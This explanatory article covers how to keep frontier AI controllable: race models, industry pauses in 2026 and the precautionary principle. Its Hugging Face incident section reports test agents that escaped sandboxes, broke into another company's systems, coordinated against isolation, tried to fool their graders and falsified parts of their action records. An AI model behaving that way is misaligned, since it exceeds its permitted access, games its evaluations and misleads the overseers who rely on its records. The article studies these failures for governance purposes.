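# Rules, social contracts and markets as ways to keep AI controllable

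## What does it mean to keep AI controllable?

Control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is people's practical ability to see what it does and to limit, correct and stop it. This is trivial for a spam filter, but it became a political issue with frontier models, the most capable AI models. A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train these models with very large amounts of computing power. They include OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers now run the models as agents, which are programs that receive a goal and then write code, use other software and take many steps without a person approving each one. Most people in the debate want such systems to stay under human control, but they disagree about how to achieve this. Some want governments to impose binding rules, some put more weight on terms that developers, states and the public accept together, and others would rely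 mostly on competition, lawsuits and private oversight.

### Four abilities

The word "practical" matters in that definition because a right to switch something off is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to use it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, lists what is needed if safety is to depend on human intervention. The people in charge must be able to tell that something is wrong, have time to act, and have a practical way to halt or restrain the system. A person may approve a decision she cannot evaluate, and an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to run its essential services without it.

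Seeing means using logs, tests and monitors that flag odd behaviour. Limiting means setting permissions and barriers, such as cutting a system off from the internet. Correcting means changing the system or its surroundings so that a fault does not come back, and stopping means halting the activity and keeping it halted. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) instead describes the capacity to direct, oversee, intervene in and override what an AI system does, while *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists only monitoring and intervention. Listing limiting and stopping separately is useful when something goes wrong, because an organisation can lose its power to limit a system and still be able to stop it.

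People can keep AI controllable without approving every action. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that fixed permissions, automated monitoring and rehearsed emergency procedures can provide much of the control, as long as people can still constrain the system when conditions change. People can also lose control of an AI that doesn't resist them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), crediting Bengio, distinguishes active loss, where the system's behaviour undermines human control, from passive loss, where people stop exercising meaningful oversight even though the controls may still work.

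### One system and a whole technology

An engineer who can halt a model has technical control of it. In public debate, people often confuse this with a society's ability to steer how AI affects it, which is a separate matter. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most writing on the subject for treating loss of control as losing control of the AI itself, when people ultimately care about things like a reliable supply of food. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, control requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with obstacles, including speed and reach as well as force; and subordinate parts whose goals do not conflict with the main one. It also requires the ability to change the goals later.

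Control then depends on who holds it and at what level. A company could have flawless technical control of its model and use it in ways that leave everybody else with no say, while a society could lose control of one system and still keep everything it cares about. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control through disruption, without any AI gaining it. Their definition is broad, and they accept that it implies humanity has been losing degrees of control for a very long time. The narrower list of four abilities is easier to check when judging laws and pledges, but their point about levels still applies, because a government, like an engineer, can be judged on whether it can see what a developer is building, limit it, get a fault corrected and stop the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* likewise describes layers of oversight, from staff and management up to regulators and government.

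### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the models ran as agents inside sandboxes (closed-off computing environments), and staff had disabled certain safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. Agents escaped the sandboxes, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one had directed them to do this. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, also took part.

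METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to OpenAI's premises for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to join the attack. Many agents had tasks with no solution and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them, and the break-in seems to have served mainly to find out how that program worked. OpenAI's own figures fit this explanation. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the agents' messages were among those 198.

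Limiting failed outright. The main protection was the barriers separating the agents from the internet and from each other, and agents had already got past both kinds during training in May.

The failure to recognise the problem lasted longer and is harder to excuse. An internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not see their significance. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its present monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, though this may be optimistic because OpenAI improved its monitoring for the investigation with hindsight. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on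 16 July, OpenAI's alarm came on 19 July, and staff connected the two a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Another worry is whether people can see what AI agents have done. METR found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing exactly which records each organization was referring to.

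The attempt to correct the agents' behaviour failed within days. On 4 July their activity brought down a shared internal service. Staff took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July. On 8 July agents were on the internet again. The repair had closed one route but had not changed the models' tendencies. OpenAI's later review found that probing of off-limits infrastructure had increased during one of the prototype's training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded it.

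Stopping is the exception, because OpenAI had the power to stop but did not use it for three weeks. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, staff traced the activity to one of the cybersecurity tests, and the people on call advised that there was no need to halt the run. After the alarm of 19 July, staff acted quickly enough. They stopped the tests within a day or so, reported the prototype's whole model family shut down by 23 July, and ended all training and use of the prototype on 25 July, though one more version from the family turned up on 29 July. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who can stop a run, and for the most severe alerts it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI's judgement about when to stop had failed, and that judgement depended on what staff could see.

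In OpenAI's defence, these tests lacked the protections that surround its products. OpenAI later found that the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure could drop more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software of its commercial service. This is more reassuring about the commercial service than about the places where developers try out their most capable models, which outsiders seldom see. METR saw this one by invitation, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, although METR states that no redaction was important to its conclusions except where its report notes otherwise. METR did not check OpenAI's own report, so the history of the missed warnings relies largely on what the company says. At the level of society, then, the ability to see what happened depended on the developer's goodwill.

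### The Collingridge dilemma

OpenAI tightened its rules after the break-in. It is normal to tighten rules after harm, but whether a society can rely on doing so is an old problem in the study of technology. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called it the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can still change it easily but cannot yet know what it will do to them. Once they know, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his description of the early stage: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

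*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control. A technology's effects only show once it has spread and people have arranged their lives around it. By then it is harder to control, because its spread has created companies, workers and customers with an interest in keeping things as they are. For example, millions of polluting cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up.

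The same article lists many successes in controlling technology over four decades, which would have been impossible if the dilemma were literally true, and explains what made them possible. In some cases the technology was new but the danger was familiar, as when a new engine emits pollutants whose chemistry is well understood. In civil aviation and nuclear power the dangers were hard to calculate, but they were confined to a limited number of facilities or standardised designs, with competent operators and several layers of protection. Regulation that lags and then catches up counts as a success only where the damage in the meantime is neither sudden nor irreversible. The article finds control hardest where the causes of harm are newly identified, where the danger depends on how people respond, or where a technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. AI looks uncomfortably close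 to that description, but only a few companies train frontier models, which makes the training more like nuclear power than like cars.

People disagree about which half of the dilemma AI is in. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) places it in the late half, because the technology is already in wide use and strict regulation now would fall hardest on good uses, such as faster scientific research, without getting rid of the malicious ones. That is plausible for the chatbots and coding tools that millions already use, but much less so for a prototype inside one company. Each new generation of models passes briefly through the early stage again, when change is easy and nobody quite knows what the model can do. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects the dilemma with what legal scholars call the pacing problem, the structural inability of legal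 institutions to keep up with technological change.

Collingridge thought there was a way out, though not through better forecasting. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* reads him as favouring governance that adapts as evidence comes in. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) offer a current version of this idea in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, California's frontier AI law. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may entrench bad policy by acting too early or leave people exposed by waiting. In their view, SB 53 eases this dilemma by making developers disclose evidence about risks that later policy can use. This helps if the evidence arrives before the harm. People who doubt it will arrive in time often appeal to the precautionary principle, which holds that serious possible harm can justify action before the harm is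 scientifically proven.

### Rules, agreements and markets

Waiting for evidence is more of a problem because the people who take the risks often don't bear them. An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity, such as the car exhaust breathed by people who live along a road. Similarly, Hugging Face had to clean up after a test that another company had chosen to run. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that the benefits of innovation generally tend to be immediate and private, while the harms tend to be delayed and collective.

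The law can deal with an externality before or after the harm occurs. An ex ante rule imposes a duty beforehand, such as the driving test a learner must pass before driving alone. Ex post liability is the duty to pay for harm once it has happened, as when a driver must pay for denting a parked car. The driving test catches some dangerous drivers early, but it also burdens all the harmless ones. Liability burdens only those who do damage, and it works best when money can repair that damage.

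Binding rules for AI mostly impose duties that apply before harm occurs. A government might require tests, disclosure or official approval, and punish developers who don't comply. Supporters point to other industries that can do great damage. *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026), an Irish Times column first published by the Financial Times, cites banking, drug manufacture and nuclear energy as industries that are rightly regulated. Rules can cover a model while it is still in the laboratory, and they bind developers who wouldn't comply voluntarily. But officials usually know less about the technology than the companies do, and a rule based on early guesses can be wrong for years.

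Agreements get their force from consent. Developers may promise one another to observe a limit, states may sign a treaty, and a public may accept terms for living with a technology, which is the subject of social contract theory. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that leading companies agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek terms with authoritarian ones. Such an agreement can apply across borders where no single country's law can. But each party may gain by breaking it while the others comply. The Irish Times column also reports the suspicion that the companies want a cosy cartel.

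Those who favour markets want customers, courts and insurers to make carelessness expensive. A company that sells unreliable systems loses business, one that causes damage pays for it, and insurers charge more to clients who take risks. No official has to foresee the danger, and the decisions stay with the people who know the technology best. The July incident shows a gap in relying on customers, because the prototype was never on sale and no buyer could reject it. Liability could still apply. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that without outside pressure from regulation, liability and market consequences, companies will go on putting short-term advantage ahead of safety.

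In practice the approaches mix. Liability needs courts and statutes, SB 53 is a binding rule that leaves companies to design their own safety practices, and a pledge can become law. The dispute is over which approach to rely on most, and how early. Rivalry makes all of them harder to carry out. The Irish Times column expects little to happen because of it, arguing that competing businesses will be unable to restrain themselves and that national security will give governments an excuse not to act.

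## Why might competition make AI harder to control?

Suppose a developer can skip a safety test before it releases its next model. In this invented example, skipping the test earns the firm 10 because the model reaches customers sooner, but adds a 1% chance of an accident that would do 10,000 worth of damage. The firm would bear 500 of that damage in repairs, lost business and compensation. Its expected cost is 1% of 500, or 5, so it comes out 5 ahead by skipping the test. The expected cost to society as a whole is 1% of 10,000, or 100. The firm skips the test even if nobody there is reckless or wrong about the risk. It would run the test only if it had to bear more than 1,000 of the damage, or if skipping earned it less than 5.

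Even a firm with no competitors would be tempted to skip the test if others bore the loss. Competition adds to the temptation by increasing what the firm loses when it delays a release. A monopolist that stops to run the test loses a few weeks of sales, but a firm with close rivals may lose the customers for good. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, expect firms to race to market regardless of the danger if breakthroughs pay well and nobody holds the firms liable for harm.

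They don't think competition always has this effect, though. They cite work by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in which fierce competition makes it harder for a scrupulous firm to win a sale but also shrinks the profit it gives up by being scrupulous. It is unclear which effect is larger in an ordinary market. But if whoever finishes first wins one very large prize, as in race models, the profit at stake stays large.

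### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

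Full precautions therefore lower a team's score by one point, and µ determines how much a point matters. A team gains little by skipping them if capabilities range from 0 to 10, but if the range is 0 to 0.5, the least able team can beat the most able by dropping its precautions.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper then solves for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

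The reasoning is simplest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team, where *e* is the level of enmity, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But each of the *n* teams already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case lowering safety makes a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), or the team chooses full safety if µ is larger than *en*. More teams or more enmity therefore lower the safety level. With many teams, each one is unlikely to win, so it has little to lose by making its own victory riskier.

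Information about capabilities increases the danger, a result the paper calls surprising. A team that doesn't know its own capability has to choose one safety level for every case, whereas a team that knows it is weak cuts its precautions to catch up. If all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, so it can take every precaution when it is far ahead but hardly any when it is barely ahead.

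The chances of disaster below come from putting µ = 2 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The pattern has exceptions. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. At µ = 4 and enmity 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. When enmity is low and skill matters little, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability rather than only their own.

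In the model, a disaster is as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else, whereas the firm in the worked example pushes the loss onto strangers. The teams still risk a disaster because each would rather gamble than lose the race. Making a developer bear the full loss from a disaster would therefore solve the problem in the worked example but not in this race.

The assumptions are strong: there is one race with one winner, every precaution slows a team down, everyone judges the risk correctly, and nobody can make a binding agreement. The commercial race looks different in at least one respect. No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so a company can survive losing one round. Some precautions also bring commercial benefits that make up for their cost. Bryan and Teodoridis suggest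 that firms competing to sell better coding assistants may produce more controllable AI even if they give little thought to safety.

The prize could still be close to winner-takes-all if an early lead in using AI to build better AI became permanent, but nobody has shown that it would. A newer two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, treats the prize's existence as uncertain and allows the harm from losing control to exceed the benefit of winning. Depending on the numbers, both players pause, both race, both would prefer to pause but fear that the other won't, or the leader pauses while the laggard races.

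### When regulating a race helps

Racing can make all developers less careful than they would like to be. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) found that a rule binding them all fixes this only under certain conditions. In its model, developers work through many rounds towards a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost in every round and move at normal speed. Unsafe ones skip the cost and move faster, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains, and in any round they may be caught and lose that round's earnings. A third type starts out safe and then copies whatever its rival did last. Developers imitate the strategies that earn most, with occasional mistakes, and the model tracks which behaviour spreads.

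Suppose an unsafe developer works *v* times as fast as a safe one, and the prize is near and much larger than any income along the way. Developers as a group then do better by being safe if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/*v*. But safe behaviour spreads by itself only if that chance is above 1 − 1/(3*v*), a much higher threshold, because an unsafe developer competing against a safe one takes the whole prize instead of half.

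If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds for the risk of a setback are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, fear of a setback is enough to keep developers careful, and a rule adds nothing. Below 33%, racing is worthwhile even after counting the setbacks, and a rule would do harm by delaying the benefits. Between the two, developers cut corners even though everyone would be better off if they were all careful, so regulation helps. When the prize is far off, careful developers tend to win out without any rule, and under some conditions a government would do better to encourage risk-taking.

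Han and colleagues offer this as a fair warning against imposing rules blindly. But they measure social welfare as the average payoff of the developers. They report that their results hold when a setback hits the other racers, but their measure still leaves out bystanders. In the worked example, 9,500 of the 10,000 loss falls on people outside the firm, and counting such losses would lower the risk at which a rule starts to help. The middle zone is also wide even if carelessness adds little speed. With a speed gain of only 10%, it runs from a 9% to a 70% chance of a setback. Nobody has measured the speed gain or the chance of a setback for frontier AI.

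### The pauses of 2026

On a crude reading of these models, no company would ever slow down alone. In 2026 two of the leading developers did.

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it was preparing for release for two weeks in the summer, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios's August article *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. In September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and on 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers voiced safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

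In a statement published on 30 November, OpenAI said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", though it gave no figure. It complained that it must make such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and it wants common standards so that cautious developers are not at a disadvantage. It has also begun to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though this information is commercially sensitive. In the race model, telling rivals how capable you are tends to increase the danger, but the model does not include agreements between them. Rivals can hardly agree on limits without a common measure, so publication may be worth the risk. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can hinder trust.

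OpenAI's pauses fit the externality argument better than they first seem to, because they followed incidents that had embarrassed the company and brought in investigators. By then, the company was bearing more of the consequences of carelessness than before.

Anthropic's record is mixed. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to hold back models that its tests showed were too dangerous until it had adequate safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported an early retreat in May 2025. The company had promised to define the next danger level and its warning signs before training models at the current level, but it released Claude Opus 4 without specifying the warning signs in the promised detail. Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that its current policy did define thresholds for the next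 level.

A larger change followed in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate from the third version of the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely resembles the public-information case of the race model, where the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead. One can defend the change, since a careful developer that stops while others continue may only let less careful ones take the lead. The drawback is that the pledge no longer applies when competition is closest.

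In November Anthropic slowed down anyway. It delayed the start of its next model's pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the time would go into improving security and alignment (making the model behave as people intend). The company was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

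Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic had separately paused the general release of some new models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research on more capable ones.

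Amodei called Anthropic's six-week training delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay is a real sacrifice if the dates are right, but outsiders cannot check them. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile but careful blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also hasn't said that anyone will monitor the 14 days, from which safety research is exempt. The post does accept that the company moved something, because Anthropic had disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month in its stock market listing prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

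Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the reason given in that filing was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from theft. A developer has good commercial reasons to guard its most valuable property, so this part of the delay is weak evidence of whether the company would give up as much to protect strangers. Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June is perhaps better evidence. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei later estimated the company probably lost much of a lead of several months by doing so.

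### Do customers, investors and staff reward safety?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, but this is weak evidence that investors reward caution. If the delay was the one in the prospectus, as Tech Trenches assumes, investors had known about it for five weeks. The company was also due to join the MSCI stock indexes at the close of trading that day, which forces funds that track those indexes to buy its shares, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains. Nolan adds that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. The price had also swung widely since the listing on 19 November, falling below the offer price before it recovered, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026).

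The rise does show that a six-week delay didn't frighten investors much, but the prospect of a slower industry worried them more. Dagens PS's *Anthropic prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that AI shares fell sharply in September after Amodei called for developers to slow down together and the heads of rival companies agreed.

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a race to the top, in which a careful developer shows that good practice is possible and others copy it to keep up. The blogger thezvi quotes his account of how this works with recruits in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, Amodei says, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies soon take more interest in the practice. thezvi finds this plausible but suspects that some candidates cite the practice to fit in.

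Amodei similarly told Fortune that business customers want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

Anthropic was more guarded when writing for investors. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company said it believes "the market will reward" safe systems but conceded that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work. The rewards for speed are easier to measure. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in the previous quarter, and that Anthropic warned investors its safety measures could slow it down relative to less constrained rivals.

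In the worked example, the firm would run the test if customers paid it a little more than 5 to do so. They might well pay if the test protected them. A business that gives an AI agent access to its files will pay extra for one that doesn't delete them, and it will notice if the agent does. So the market is likely to reward reliability, data protection and obedience to the user. Customers have much less reason to pay for a precaution that protects strangers, or one that applies to a prototype the developer never sells. Precautions against a rare catastrophe are even harder for customers to reward, because a careless firm and a careful one can have identical records for years.

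Investors take a broader view than customers, since lawsuits, bans and scandals all affect the share price. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious incident involving any company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless developer therefore shares the reputational damage with its careful rivals, as in the worked example. The share price is also no guide to the most extreme risks. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, notes that Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone.

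Staff are the best placed of the three, because they can see models that no customer has used and can object before any harm occurs. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. But staff have limited influence. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety, and Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company, some arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable successors with less and less human work. Researchers who threaten to leave have power only while the company needs them. Tech Trenches reports that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude models now lead 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

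## What does the precautionary principle ask for, and is it coherent?

In the worked example of the skipped safety test, everybody knew the chance of an accident was 1%. Nobody knows this figure for a new frontier model, so a developer that wants to skip a test can reply that no one has proved the danger. Supporters of the precautionary principle reject that reply. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) traces the idea to 1970s West Germany, where the government was trying to deal with acid rain and North Sea pollution. More than 20 definitions now exist. According to the OECD's *The precautionary principle*, none is universally accepted, though several share the idea that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to avoid acting against a serious threat. The definitions differ over who has to prove what, and over how much a precaution may cost.

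### Weak and strong versions

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where damage could be serious or irreversible, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" to justify putting off cost-effective steps that would protect the environment. States need only act according to their capabilities. Principle 15 rules out one reason for delay, but it doesn't specify which measure a government should choose or who must prove that an activity is safe.

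The strong version dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement appears in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), from SEHN, the environmental health network that convened the meeting. Under it, any threat of harm to health or the environment is enough to call for precautions, and whoever proposes an activity bears the burden of proof. The statement doesn't mention costs. The participants objected that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had hurt them. They also wanted decisions to include the people who might be harmed and to consider every alternative, including not going ahead.

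Both versions concern health and the environment, but they can also be applied to a frontier developer. OpenAI, for example, left monitors off during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Under the weak version, a lack of proof that agents would escape would not have justified this, provided the monitors cost little compared with the damage they might prevent. Under the strong version, OpenAI would have had to show before the tests began that its barriers would contain the agents, hear from outsiders whose systems were at risk, and consider not running the tests at all.

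The Wingspread statement assigns the burden of proof but sets no standard for how convincing OpenAI's evidence would have to be. Kaivanto identifies a "super-strong" version, put forward by Blackwelder in 2002, under which nobody may proceed until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. This is a stricter standard than criminal courts require for a conviction. No developer could meet it for a general-purpose model, because users can ask the model for almost anything and no finite set of tests covers every request.

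A burden of proof is much less unusual when the standard can be met. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from an American think tank that is critical of the principle, gives the example of medicines. A drug company must test a new drug extensively before American regulators let it onto the market, and monitoring continues afterwards because trials cannot reveal every side effect. Some disputes over who should carry the burden of proof for AI are really about what standard the proof must meet. A developer might accept a duty to show that a model is very probably safe for a stated use, but reject a duty to show that it can never do harm.

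### The principle in EU law

In the European Union (EU) the principle has legal force, most clearly in environmental policy. Article 191 of the treaty, reproduced in LSU Law's *The Precautionary Principle*, requires that policy to be based on the principle but does not define it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, issued guidelines for applying it in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which also covers human, animal and plant health. These guidelines are closer to Rio than to Wingspread. As the Commission summarised them, a precaution must be proportionate and consistent with similar measures, and officials must examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting, and review the measure as new data come in. Officials can require producers to prove safety, but case by case and "not as a general rule", according to edie's *EC defends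 precautionary principle but puts brakes on its unfettered use*.

The principle can work for or against a government in court. *Fact or Fiction* examines a case in which a French criminal court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU's pesticide regulation was compatible with the principle. More often, governments cite it to defend measures that lack robust evidence, according to the University of Birmingham's *Is litigation driving a “financial” precautionary principle?* (2025). The same piece quotes Advocate General Bobek, an adviser to the Court, who said that the principle's content, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder. Judges have been more disciplined than this suggests. Bodson (2025) finds that in cases about COVID-19 restrictions, they kept the usual proportionality test but required less proof from governments.

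The EU's AI Act mixes precaution with proportionality. Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, regards its outright bans, such as the one on social scoring by governments, as precaution in practice, while its other duties scale with the risk. For frontier developers, the clearest reference to the principle is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way of showing compliance with the Act. Developers that sign it accept that the principle is important for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with existing data. They must consider where capabilities and adoption are heading as well as what a model can do today, and estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built so far.

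The code puts part of the burden of proof on developers, since a signatory must assess a model's risks and find them acceptable before placing it on the market. But each developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so it strongly influences the standard of proof. The code also requires the full assessment mainly for market release, with lighter tests during development, so it is less strict about an unreleased prototype like the one in the Hugging Face break-in.

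### Does the strong version forbid everything?

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein largely accepts the weak version, but in *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues against the strong one. If the principle forbids any course of action that might cause serious harm until someone has disproved the harm, it also applies to regulation, because regulation can cause serious harm too. Doing nothing might also be harmful, so the principle forbids every option.

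If a developer builds a model that is good at finding security flaws, for example, nobody can prove that either releasing or withholding it is harmless. Criminals may use a released model to break into hospitals. But without the model, hospitals may fail to find and repair the same flaws before criminals discover them by other means.

Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people look at some risks and overlook others. They focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and they mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain. A patient who dies because of a faulty AI diagnosis makes the news, but nobody can name the patient who would have lived if a better system had arrived a year earlier. This bias doesn't always favour caution, because a catastrophe that has never happened is also hard to picture.

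Defenders can answer that the Wingspread participants asked for a comparison of alternatives, not a ban on all of them, and that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the change. This breaks the deadlock, but only by favouring the status quo, which includes diseases and poverty that a new technology might relieve. OECD's *The PP and innovation* imagines a modern regulator deciding whether to approve the first steam engine. Knowing about global warming, the regulator could reasonably refuse, and humanity would not have escaped general scarcity. The OECD finds the risk of paralysis greatest when officials use the principle for yes-or-no decisions, and prefers small pilots or approval with regular reviews. This advice is sensible as long as the worst result of a pilot is also small.

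### Peterson's theorem

Sunstein's objection would be much weaker if people counted all the risks on every side, but the philosopher Martin Peterson argues in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006) that the principle would still fail. He defines it as a rule that ranks one action below another if it is more likely to end in a fatal outcome and the fatal outcomes are equally bad. He then proves that no ranking can obey this rule and also meet a set of other conditions that he thinks any rational ranking must meet.

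The trade-off condition causes most of the trouble. Roughly, it requires that if a good non-fatal result becomes less likely, some reduction in the risk of a fatal result would exactly make up for the loss. Suppose a developer can release a model now, with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe and large benefits, or wait, with a lower risk and smaller benefits. The condition implies that at some lower risk, say 0.1%, the two options are equally good. This contradicts Peterson's version of the precautionary principle, under which waiting is strictly better at 0.1%, and even at 0.199%. Anyone who gives absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe has to accept that no benefit, however large, justifies even a tiny increase in that risk.

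Peterson offers a second theorem against a weaker wording and concludes that no version of the principle is coherent. Thomas Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) argues that Peterson's rule represents the principle poorly, and that the trade-off condition is doubtful when people cannot measure the outcomes on one scale. The first point seems right about the Rio version, because Principle 15 refers to cost-effective measures and so does not give precaution absolute priority. The theorem is a stronger objection to some campaigners' claim that no benefit could justify any risk of extinction, which would require them to refuse a cure for cancer to avoid a one-in-a-trillion danger.

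### Three repairs

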